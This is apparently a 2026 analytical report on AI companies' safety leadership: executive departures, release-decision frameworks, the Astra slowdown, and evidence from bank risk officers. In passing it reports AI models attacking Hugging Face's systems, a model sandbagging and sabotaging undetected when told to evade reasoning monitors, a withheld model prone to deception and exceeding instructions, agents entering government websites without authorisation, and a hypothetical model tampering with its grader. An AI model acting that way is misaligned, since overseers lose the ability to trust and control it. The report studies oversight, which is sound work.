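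Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, was blunter. He had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and never held a safety post. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing to be first because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Hajdari (2026) reported that he left the industry, which rules out a better offer from a competitor as his motive.

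Turnover at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was so high that the loss of its safety leader barely stands out. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led both research and safety, resigned in February 2026 with a message thanking Musk. Nolan (2026) counted him as the sixth of the 12 founders to leave in *X-odus*. By the end of March, Musk was reportedly the only founder left, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

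When people are leaving from across a company, a single departure is weak evidence about safety in particular. Former staff's statements are better evidence about xAI. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports one former employee's claims that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Musk said he had restructured the company to work faster and had to part with some people. An engineer, Devin Kim, has since sued. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his allegation that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders. Kim's claim is unproven and he has a financial interest in the case, but the claim concerns a specific event that a court can examine.

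### People who stayed

Some companies have kept the same person in the role for years. Natasha Crampton has been Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer since 2019, according to *Natasha Crampton*, a profile by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU. She signed a foreword to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* and was still writing under the same job title in September.

Paula Goldman started as chief ethical and humane use officer at Salesforce, a business software company, on 7 January 2019. Salesforce (2018) announced that she would report to its chief equality officer. According to Salesforce, she still had her original title seven years later, in February 2026, and had also risen to executive vice-president in the product organisation, which builds the software.

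Francesca Rossi was already IBM's global leader for AI ethics in 2019, when The New York Times' *Francesca Rossi* listed her as a conference speaker. In 2026, SNF Nostos' *Francesca Rossi* described her as IBM's global leader for responsible AI and AI governance, a broader title for similar work. Her colleague Christina Montgomery, who chaired IBM's AI ethics board, became chief privacy officer in 2019, according to Bryant's *IBM’s CPO ‘on the cutting edge’ of technology in privacy*. Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM’s Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025) reported that Montgomery left after about six years in that job to become chief privacy and trust officer at General Motors.

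These four cases came from a search for long tenures, so they don't show the average tenure, and neither do the news stories about OpenAI. They do show that some people can last in this kind of job.

The reasons they lasted are less certain. Salesforce and IBM mostly sell AI to other businesses, whose lawyers ask about its risks before they sign, so an ethics chief can help with sales. Both companies are also old for the industry and have settled management. The main difference may be that Goldman has never had to decide whether a model is too good at cyberattacks to release. An executive can also last for years because the post never obstructs anyone's plans.

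### Could chance produce three exits in a year?

Suppose a company has six safety posts, and each has a 25% chance of losing its holder in a given year. The figure is illustrative, though close to the turnover of security chiefs at listed companies. If the exits are independent, meaning that one person's leaving does not make another's more likely, the chances are:

- no exits: 0.75 multiplied by itself six times, or about 18%;
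- exactly one: about 36%, because any of the six could be the one who goes;
- exactly two: about 30%, because there are 15 possible pairs.

Two or fewer people leave in 83% of years, so three or more leave in the other 17%, about one year in six, even when nothing is wrong.

The odds are even higher across an industry. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI each had six such posts, there would be a 67% chance that at least one company lost three or more of the people in them in a year. Reporters would then write about that company. A reader who knew only that some AI company had lost three safety leaders in a year would have learned very little.

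July 2026 was more unusual than that, because Heidecke, Achiam and Bakalar all left OpenAI that month. On the same assumptions, six posts would lose three or more holders in the same calendar month in only about 0.3% of years. The exits probably shared a cause rather than coinciding by chance.

A reorganisation could explain several departures close together. When a company merges two departments, several managers lose their jobs or their independence at once, and others choose that moment to leave. Heidecke's exit followed such a merger.

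Suppose the company in the six-post example reorganises in one year out of five, and that each holder then has a 65% chance of leaving, compared with 15% in a quiet year. The average chance of leaving is still 25% a year. Three or more holders now leave in about 21% of years, only slightly more often than before, but more than four-fifths of those years include a reorganisation. The chance of losing five or all six rises from 0.5% to about 6%. So for an outsider, a cluster of exits is mostly evidence that the company has reorganised, which it has usually announced already.

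Counting three exits from one reorganisation as three separate warnings would be a mistake, and it is more useful to ask why the company reorganised. In a memo on the OpenAI merger, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Mark Chen cited "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". That is a sensible reason to bring safety staff closer to research, but a company would also give it if independent safety staff had been slowing it down.

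### Innocent and worrying reasons

The simplest innocent explanation for a departure is money. OpenAI had recently bought back shares from its employees, and two former employees told Forlini that many people made about $10 million, including some who were not in leadership. xAI's founders stood to gain a windfall from the merger with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Small (2026), in *Half of Elon Musk’s xAI Founding Team Has Now Left the Company*, called the splits amicable and added that it was a great time to raise money for an AI start-up.

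But a windfall makes every kind of exit easier, whether a safety leader is content and ready to retire or angry and tired of the job. It also doesn't explain reassignments, such as those of the three heads of preparedness who left that post but stayed at OpenAI.

Some executives also leave for work elsewhere. Lilian Weng left OpenAI's safety systems post to co-found Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up, and Montgomery went to General Motors. Neither move has to be explained by trouble at the company they left. Moves between AI companies are harder to interpret. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, notes that several former OpenAI staff had gone to Anthropic. Someone who does that may want a better job, or may think that Anthropic handles safety better, and an outsider can't tell which from the move alone.

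Exhaustion is common in comparable work. Sophos cites figures showing that 75% of security chiefs are considering a change of job and 99% work extra hours every week. Simo stepped away from OpenAI because of poor health, as did Greg Yang from xAI, according to Nolan's article on the xAI founders. But burnout doesn't entirely clear a company of blame, because a safety leader who has too few staff or keeps losing arguments will burn out sooner.

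Some people who leave say they can do more good from outside. Achiam was one of them, and according to AInauten he told colleagues that no single incident had made him leave. There is no reason to doubt him, but his choice implies a judgement about how much he could achieve from inside. As chief futurist he could only advise, and he may have found that he could not achieve much.

More worryingly, a safety leader might leave because the company ignored them, denied them resources or punished them for objecting. The evidence is mostly first-hand testimony. Jan Leike complained that safety had come second to products at OpenAI, Sharma wrote of pressure at Anthropic, and Kim alleges retaliation at xAI. All three spoke after leaving, and people who leave unhappy are more likely to speak out than people who leave for a start-up. Still, staff at different companies have described much the same pressure.

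Pay, job offers and fatigue could account for most of the individual exits, but they explain much less well why OpenAI let so many of the posts lapse. OpenAI filled Weng's post at once but left the preparedness post open for most of a year after Quiñonero Candela moved. Because a company chooses whether to fill an empty post, what it does with the post is better evidence of its priorities than the exit itself.

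### How far one exit should move an outsider

An executive's departure is evidence of trouble only to the extent that such departures are more common at troubled companies than at healthy ones.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI companies, 300 routinely overrule their safety staff. An outsider who knows nothing else about a company in the group should put the chance that it is one of the 300 at 30%. If a safety leader leaves early and quietly in a given year at 50% of those 300 companies and at 30% of the other 700, that makes 150 and 210 companies, or 360 altogether. An outsider who sees such a departure should raise the estimate to 150 out of 360, about 42%.

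Public disagreement is rarer and is stronger evidence. Suppose a safety leader leaves and publicly states a disagreement over safety at 20% of the companies that overrule their staff and at 4% of the others, where a leader might misjudge the company or hold unusually strict views. Such a departure would then raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that the company overrules its staff from 30% to about 68%. The table shows both cases, along with the companies where the leader stays. All the figures are illustrative.

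| What the safety leader does | Among the 300 that overrule | Among the 700 that do not | Belief that the company overrules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves early and quietly | 150 | 210 | 42% |
| Leaves and states a disagreement | 60 | 28 | 68% |
| Stays | 90 | 462 | 16% |

A quiet exit raises an outsider's belief that the company is unhealthy from 30% to 42%, which is far from enough to justify near certainty. If healthy companies lost their safety leaders quietly in 45% of years instead of 30%, which is not absurd for an AI company in 2026, the belief would rise only to 32%.

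Repeated exits are stronger evidence than a single one if they are independent. Three quiet exits with unrelated causes would raise the belief to about 66%. If all three resulted from one reorganisation, they should count as little more than a single exit, and the belief should stay closer to 42%. For the July departures at OpenAI, it should be closer to the lower figure, because they came during a wider change of management and none of the three leaders publicly blamed a safety decision.

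Outsiders can also infer more from a specific complaint, because they can check it. OpenAI had promised its superalignment team 20% of its computing power, according to The Next Web. When Leike, a leader of that team, resigned and complained that safety came second, outsiders could compare his complaint with that public promise. Sharma's letter gave them much less to check, so they should give it less weight. Silence proves little either way, since some departing employees have signed agreements that limit what they can say.

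The bottom row of the table, which treats a leader's staying as mildly reassuring, is the least reliable, and at Anthropic it would have been misleading. When Coxon resigned, two people who led safety work there publicly agreed with much of what he had written, Nolan reported. Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried, and that companies kept building partly out of fear that less responsible rivals would get ahead. Neither man said that Anthropic had overruled him. But someone who accepts that argument about rivals has a reason to stay even after losing a dispute over safety, so an outsider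 could not tell from a long tenure whether the company had listened.

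## Can the holders of these posts stop or delay a model?

No published rule at OpenAI gives the head of safety the power to stop a model. The chief executive decides after hearing from an internal advisory group, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic has given a named officer a share in the decision, while the other large American developers have mostly assigned it to groups of unnamed executives.

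OpenAI slowed one model in August 2026 and held back another in September. Its safety leaders explained both decisions in public, but this does not show that they made them.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was in force when the company released its Astra model. It covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm considerably more dangerous, and Critical if it opens a new route. Severe harm here means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

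A release goes through six steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first, such as red teaming by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how it could cause severe harm, which protections are in place and how well they work.
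4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the protections inadequate and proposes others.
5. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group does the expert work in this procedure but has little power. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. The group cannot delay a launch by withholding its advice, because the framework expressly denies it the ability to "filibuster" and lets Leadership decide without consulting it.

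The head of safety appears in the decision procedure only once, as the "safety organization leader" who works with the group to oversee the framework. This role gives her no vote and no right of approval. She may have more power in practice, since she could sit on the advisory group or chair it. Sam Altman could even designate her to make the final decision, which would put her near the top of the decision hierarchy, but he could also designate someone who doesn't work on safety. The framework identifies neither the group's members nor the person designated.

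A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules on advanced AI. The people who may propose changes to it include the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness and the general counsel. For release decisions, it refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU responsible for compliance.

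OpenAI (2026) published this second framework on 28 May. Less than three months later, after Dylan Scandinaro's move, one of the two safety posts in the document was apparently vacant.

Under the Preparedness Framework, safety leaders, like all other employees, can also report a suspected breach and ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits for sensitive material. A chief executive who overruled the group would therefore risk staff finding out, but only if someone asked. That risk is a real restraint in a company whose researchers can easily find other jobs.

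### Release decisions at other companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the clearest case of a company giving the holder of a safety post a formal say in whether a model goes ahead. Under the May 2025 version, staff tested a model and compiled a report on its capabilities. If the model needed stronger safeguards, they compiled a second report on those. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then decided together whether to go ahead. Before a model that needed the stronger safeguards was released, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that elects some of the directors.

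The officer also had to approve training and deployment decisions, handle staff reports of non-compliance, and tell the board promptly about any breach that created a material risk of catastrophe. The policy did not set out what would happen if the officer and the chief executive disagreed.

In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A co-founder is hard to ignore or dismiss, but Kaplan also helped lead the development of the models he had to judge.

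The power of a right to sign off also depends on the standard it enforces. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The company argued that the world would be less safe if one developer stopped while its rivals continued. An officer who wants to delay a model now has to win that argument first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, days before OpenAI announced a pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

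The other companies' frameworks are less specific about individuals. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for a response plan when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. Corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the plan. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from the same month, staff send their test results and a recommendation to the "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, who make the final decision or delegate it. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, would be an obvious candidate, but the framework gives no names or titles.

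Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also of February 2025, a leadership team can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI said it intended to assign a "risk owner" to each main danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. This comes closer than Meta or Google to naming who is answerable, but the framework did not give risk owners the power to block a release.

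The table places each post or group according to these published rules. Companies revise them often, so the year matters.

| Company and version | Post or group | Place on the ladder | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Consulted, though Leadership can decide without it | Its members |
| OpenAI, 2025 and 2026 | Head of safety systems | Advising | Whether she sits on the group, or decides on the chief executive's behalf |
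| OpenAI, 2026 | Head of preparedness | Advising | Whether anyone still holds the post |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Responsible scaling officer | Signing off jointly with the chief executive; access to the board | Who prevails in a disagreement |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Safety councils | Signing off on response plans | Whether one member can block a plan |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Executive officers for AI governance | Signing off | Which officers, and to whom they delegate |
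| Meta, 2025 | Leadership team | Signing off | Its members |
| xAI, 2025 | Risk owners | Unclear | Their names, and who decides on releases |

None of these texts gives a single safety executive a veto that the chief executive can't override, though Anthropic's officer came closest to having one. At OpenAI, the power to overrule the chief executive belongs to the board and its Safety and Security Committee. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, says the committee has four members and is led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

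### Who slowed Astra in August 2026?

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments.

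OpenAI then paused only the internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework.

Under its framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it also controls when the halt ends. The 2025 version of the framework set out detailed safeguards only for the High threshold, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI still described that update as future work in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

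In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at a task. The company was also holding back its largest planned training run. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development for safety.

Press accounts tended to merge the training pause with the response to Astra's test results. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", referring to the company that its models had attacked in July. But two weeks later OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after that incident, to harden its systems. Almost any executive would agree to a pause after a public accident, but safety staff are there to slow a model because of a test result, before it has harmed anyone.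 The measures of 7 August are therefore better evidence than the pause that safety staff could do this.

OpenAI has not said who made either decision. The announcements of 7 and 18 August both list "OpenAI" as the author and use "we" throughout. Neither mentions the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or any safety post.

Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said of the slowdown that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal" (interview quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). This shows that she knew the state of the work and that OpenAI was willing to let her discuss it, but it doesn't show that she ordered the pause.

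If OpenAI followed its framework, the advisory group assessed the evidence and Altman, or someone he designated, decided. Safety staff were almost certainly involved, since the research leader for cybersecurity reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. But no public record shows that Jain recommended the slowdown or that anyone resisted it.

### Who released it in September?

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

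OpenAI gave fairly detailed evidence. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers also set traps based on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model given a very hard task would attack the systems around it instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI at first limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

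OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI still judged Astra better behaved overall, and found no sign that it hid its reasoning in code. Accepting that trade-off could be reasonable. Under the Preparedness Framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive or a designated person, but OpenAI's announcements do not identify who made it.

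Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Amelia Glaese, vice-president of research, briefed reporters on Astra's Critical rating. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* reports that Altman wrote publicly that "caution is warranted". So a safety executive told the public about the danger and the chief executive described the general attitude, but nobody said publicly who had approved the launch.

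The delay is also hard to measure. Astra came out just under four weeks after the first warning, but The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not announced a launch date beforehand. The slowdown may have cost the company a month of sales or almost nothing. OpenAI also had to use more computing power for its expanded monitoring, which it estimated took about 20% as much as the work being monitored.

People much less senior than Jain or Glaese had the clearest power to stop work. When OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that the people alerted can stop the work. It also describes new alignment tests that a model must pass before wider use inside the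 company.

This is a good rule by the standards of the ladder because it has a trigger and a deadline, and the work stops unless someone can show that it is safe. The rule also remains in force after a resignation, because it applies to whoever is on duty. But it covers training and internal use, not launches. OpenAI has published nothing similar for a head of safety who has doubts about a finished model.

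### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-4o

Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI had delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of September because its researchers had raised concerns. Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

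Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, wrote that the decision cancelled a planned October release. He relayed Jain's explanation that the model had done badly in alignment tests and was more inclined than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions. Jackson credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

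This is the best evidence that safety staff at OpenAI can affect a release. OpenAI had planned a release date, researchers objected, and the model did not come out. The senior safety executive explained why in more detail than anyone had for Astra in August. She may well have made the decision, or at least made it very hard for Altman to decide otherwise. The timing probably helped, since OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

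An outsider still can't tell what "the bar" was. The Preparedness Framework has no separate threshold for deception, though OpenAI counts signs of deception against a model when judging whether the safeguards are adequate. The next head of safety inherits the bar if it was a fixed score, but will have to earn the same trust if it was Jain's judgement.

The procedure worked badly at OpenAI in 2024. The Washington Post reported that July that the company had squeezed its preparedness tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. Staff told the newspaper that OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the preparedness team said that the schedule had been too tight but that the tests had met the company's standards. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

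OpenAI had a written policy and a named head of preparedness by then, but the launch date still seems to have determined how long the tests could take. No evidence has emerged that GPT-4o was dangerous in the ways the framework covered. But a safety team with a week to test a model has little chance of finding a reason to delay it.

In April 2025 The Decoder covered reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, defended the balance between speed and thoroughness. The framework published that month called for automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. Automation can make a short test period adequate, but the framework sets no minimum number of days, so a safety leader cannot cite one when a launch date is moved earlier.

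### What ethics staff have told researchers

Interview studies of less senior staff describe work without decision rights more fully. Most of those interviewed dealt with the ethics of ordinary products, such as unfair treatment of some users, and the interviews predate companies' frameworks for catastrophic risk.

In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) used interviews and observation of the industry to study "ethics owners", their term for the people in Silicon Valley companies whose job was to deal with ethical problems. They found that ethics owners had to fit their work to three beliefs already strong in these companies: that talented engineers can be trusted to work out what is right, that technical fixes solve most problems, and that the market limits what a company can afford to do. An ethics owner who accepted these beliefs could get a checklist adopted, but it was much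 harder to argue that the company shouldn't build a product at all.

In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations about how responsible AI work was done, how it was changing and what they would like to see. In the most common pattern, organisations acted after bad publicity or outside pressure, and individuals often pushed the work forward without clear responsibility or reward for it. OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face incident fits this pattern, but its response to Astra's test results does not.

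The most relevant study is by Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They interviewed about 25 people, most of whom worked on AI ethics in technology companies, and found a gap between the policies their employers announced and what happened in product teams. Three obstacles came up repeatedly:

- Product launches took priority, so ethics staff had to persuade a team to spend time on something that might delay its main goal.
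- Companies rewarded results they could measure, and ethical improvements are hard to measure.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on, and they had to start again with new colleagues.

As a result, people who raised a problem did so at their own risk, and those from marginalised groups felt this most. The third obstacle applies directly to OpenAI, where repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff by the summer of 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Next Web. Someone who depends on a friendly product manager may lose all their influence when that manager moves, whereas a written right to sign off survives a reorganisation until somebody changes the rule.

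These studies may overrepresent ethics staff who feel ignored, since such staff may be keener to talk to researchers. None of the studies compared companies that gave ethics staff formal powers with similar companies that didn't. A head of safety at OpenAI in 2026 also has advantages these staff lacked, including a published threshold and a chief executive who talks about the danger in public. Still, all three studies found that ethics staff mostly worked by persuasion, and that persuasion was weakest when a launch was close.

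### Does influence matter more than written power?

Many people who have worked in large organisations would find the ladder of authority too formal. A head of safety whom the chief executive trusts can stop a launch with a phone call. One who has a veto without that trust may find that colleagues withhold information, meet without them and present the launch as settled. Using a veto against the chief executive might work only once, since the chief executive can usually replace the head of safety.

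The events of 2026 partly support this. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though its published rules gave no safety executive the power to require that. At Anthropic, Kaplan's standing as a co-founder probably mattered as much as anything in the responsible scaling officer's job description.

OpenAI slowed Astra about a month after Heidecke's exit became public, when Jain and Glaese were both new to their posts. This complicates the usual argument that an executive's influence leaves with them. If the company's caution had depended on Heidecke's personal influence, it should have weakened then.

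Three things may explain why it did not. Jain and Glaese were not newcomers to OpenAI and may already have had Altman's trust. The Hugging Face incident had frightened the company. And the Preparedness Framework had defined a Critical cyber capability more than a year earlier, so nobody had to persuade Altman in August that such a model called for special measures. The incident probably mattered most, but OpenAI could count on having only the written threshold next time.

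Written powers also create a record when a chief executive overrules the head of safety. If the head of safety has to sign a release and refuses, a chief executive who wants to go ahead must overrule the refusal, and the board or a court can later find the record. A trusted adviser who has only influence can lose the same argument in private without anyone else knowing. OpenAI already records the advisory group's recommendations and its reasons, so requiring the head of safety's signature as well would add little work. The requirement would not stop a determined chief executive, but the board would know whom to ask about the release.

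## Is safety better held by one executive or spread across research teams?

Evidence from other organisations, none of them AI companies, suggests that safety staff should work inside the research teams and that someone outside those teams should be able to reject the result. Evidence is mixed on whether appointing a senior executive is enough by itself.

Safety staff can be embedded in research and product teams, where they report to those teams' leaders, or work in an independent function whose reporting line excludes the people who build and sell the models. OpenAI moved towards embedding in July 2026, when it merged safety with research.

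### The case for embedding

An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider, according to 徐, that making the right safety decisions requires understanding what the models can do, and that making the right research decisions requires understanding the possible harm.

Suppose a model in training learns to get full marks on a coding exercise by tampering with the program that grades it. A safety researcher working on the training run might notice within hours and have the exercise fixed before the model starts cheating on other tasks. A reviewer who first sees the finished model may find only that it sometimes cheats, and by then the company can do little except retrain it or monitor it more closely. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* makes the same point about any safety team brought in at the end of development.

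Some of the danger arises before a launch. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a head of safety who could only refuse releases would have had no power to stop it. In August OpenAI wrote that the incident had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

OpenAI similarly argues that several teams should build ethics into the whole process of developing a model, according to 新浪网's *Open AI首席AI伦理官入职未满一年离职* (2026). One ethicist cannot attend every meeting where a team decides how a model should talk to a lonely or confused user. If a company makes one person responsible for ethics, everyone else may feel free not to think about it.

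Speed matters too, as Mark Chen argued in defending the merger. Gizmodo's generous reading of the change is that the industry is young and the points where it needs safety checks keep moving. A separate department with a fixed checklist could easily keep testing for outdated problems.

These are good reasons for safety staff to sit with researchers, but they don't settle who should set the safety staff's pay or who should decide when safety staff disagree with the head of research. A company could put a safety researcher on a training team and have someone other than the head of research make both decisions.

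### The case for independence

People who have spent a year building a model want it to succeed, and test results are often ambiguous. Suppose a model stays below a danger threshold in three test runs and crosses it in the fourth. A researcher whose launch is days away may honestly conclude that the fourth run was faulty, while someone with no stake in the launch may just as honestly ask for ten more runs.

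David Robinson wrote in his resignation essay that OpenAI's trial-and-error method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures were growing as the models became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Safety staff embedded in research teams can speed up the cycle of failure and repair, but someone still has to decide which failures would be too large to learn from, and the people running the cycle are badly placed to do that.

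Managers can also fire the embedded staff who are supposed to check them. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. The reported reason was that they had mishandled sensitive information. They responded in a public letter, and OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a statement. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, but if management alone can dismiss those who investigate its failures, their colleagues have no good way to tell a fair dismissal from a reprisal.

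Spreading safety work across teams could also leave nobody who sees all the risks together. When OpenAI divided its preparedness work by subject, Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI preparedness team* that "no single team now holds the whole picture". A model might fall just short of the risk thresholds for both cyberattacks and self-improvement, and two specialists might each clear it. Someone who read both reports might worry that the model could break into computers and improve its own ability to do so.

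This objection is weaker than it looked in August, because the specialists' shared boss, Saachi Jain, can compare their reports. But Jain has to convince Mia Glaese of the need for a delay, and Glaese also wants the research to move quickly.

波波夫 argues that spreading responsibility for ethics across many teams in Silicon Valley weakens dedicated oversight, but also that ethics officers with their own post have prestige without power. These criticisms can both be true. Independence has another drawback, since researchers may treat a safety department outside their teams as a police force and stop telling it things.

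### Risk officers at banks

Banks offer the best evidence. Many have appointed chief risk officers (CROs), who oversee the risks that lenders and traders take, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested the banks all at once.

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined whether the reporting line of a bank's chief risk officer (CRO) was related to its share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 and its return on equity. They studied up to 372 US banks and controlled for factors such as board size and the chief executive's shareholding. Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board lost significantly less than banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual signs of good governance, such as a more independent board, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with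 worse performance.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, followed just over 70 large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They scored each one on the strength of its risk management, using measures such as these:

- whether the bank had a CRO, and whether that person was among its five best-paid executives;
- how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's;
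- how often the board's risk committee met, and whether its independent members knew banking.

Banks with higher scores had smaller share-price losses on the worst 5% of trading days in the following year. Those that had scored well before the crisis also had fewer bad loans during it.

Neither study establishes causation. A cautious board may both give its CRO more power and avoid bad mortgages, which would make the CRO seem responsible for the effects of the board's caution. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to reduce this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, but a bank's attitude to risk can change at the same time as its organisation chart.

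Berg (2015) came closer to showing causation in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, a study of about 75,000 mortgage applications at one large bank. Loan officers could approve applications themselves unless the applicant's figures fell on the risky side of a fixed cutoff, in which case the bank's risk managers had to take part. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff were almost identical, so any large difference in their default rates was probably due to the review. The risk managers' involvement cut the default rate by more than half.

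This effect is large, and the arrangement resembles a safety framework because the bank set a threshold in advance and brought in someone who did not sell loans when it was crossed. Of the bank studies, this study most strongly supports requiring an independent sign-off on a model that reaches a danger threshold.

In contrast, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that large US banks that appointed a chief risk officer (CRO) went on to hold more of the new kinds of derivatives, some of which were very risky. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of a bond. The study covered 157 banks between 1995 and 2010. It attributes the increase to CROs seeing their job as raising the share price, and to trading managers policing themselves less once somebody else held the CRO title.

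The second explanation supports OpenAI's warning about leaving ethics to one person. The first should worry OpenAI, because it advertised for a head of preparedness and offered equity on top of a salary. A safety leader who owns shares in a company about to go public also gains from a smooth launch.

The bank studies cover much the same years, but their findings can be reconciled because they examined different things. Pernell and colleagues studied what happened when a bank appointed a chief risk officer (CRO), Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing the CRO had once appointed, and Berg studied a decision in which risk managers had to take part. Together, the studies suggest that a title without power may do harm and that a specific right to take part in decisions can do a lot of good.

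### Diversity and sustainability posts

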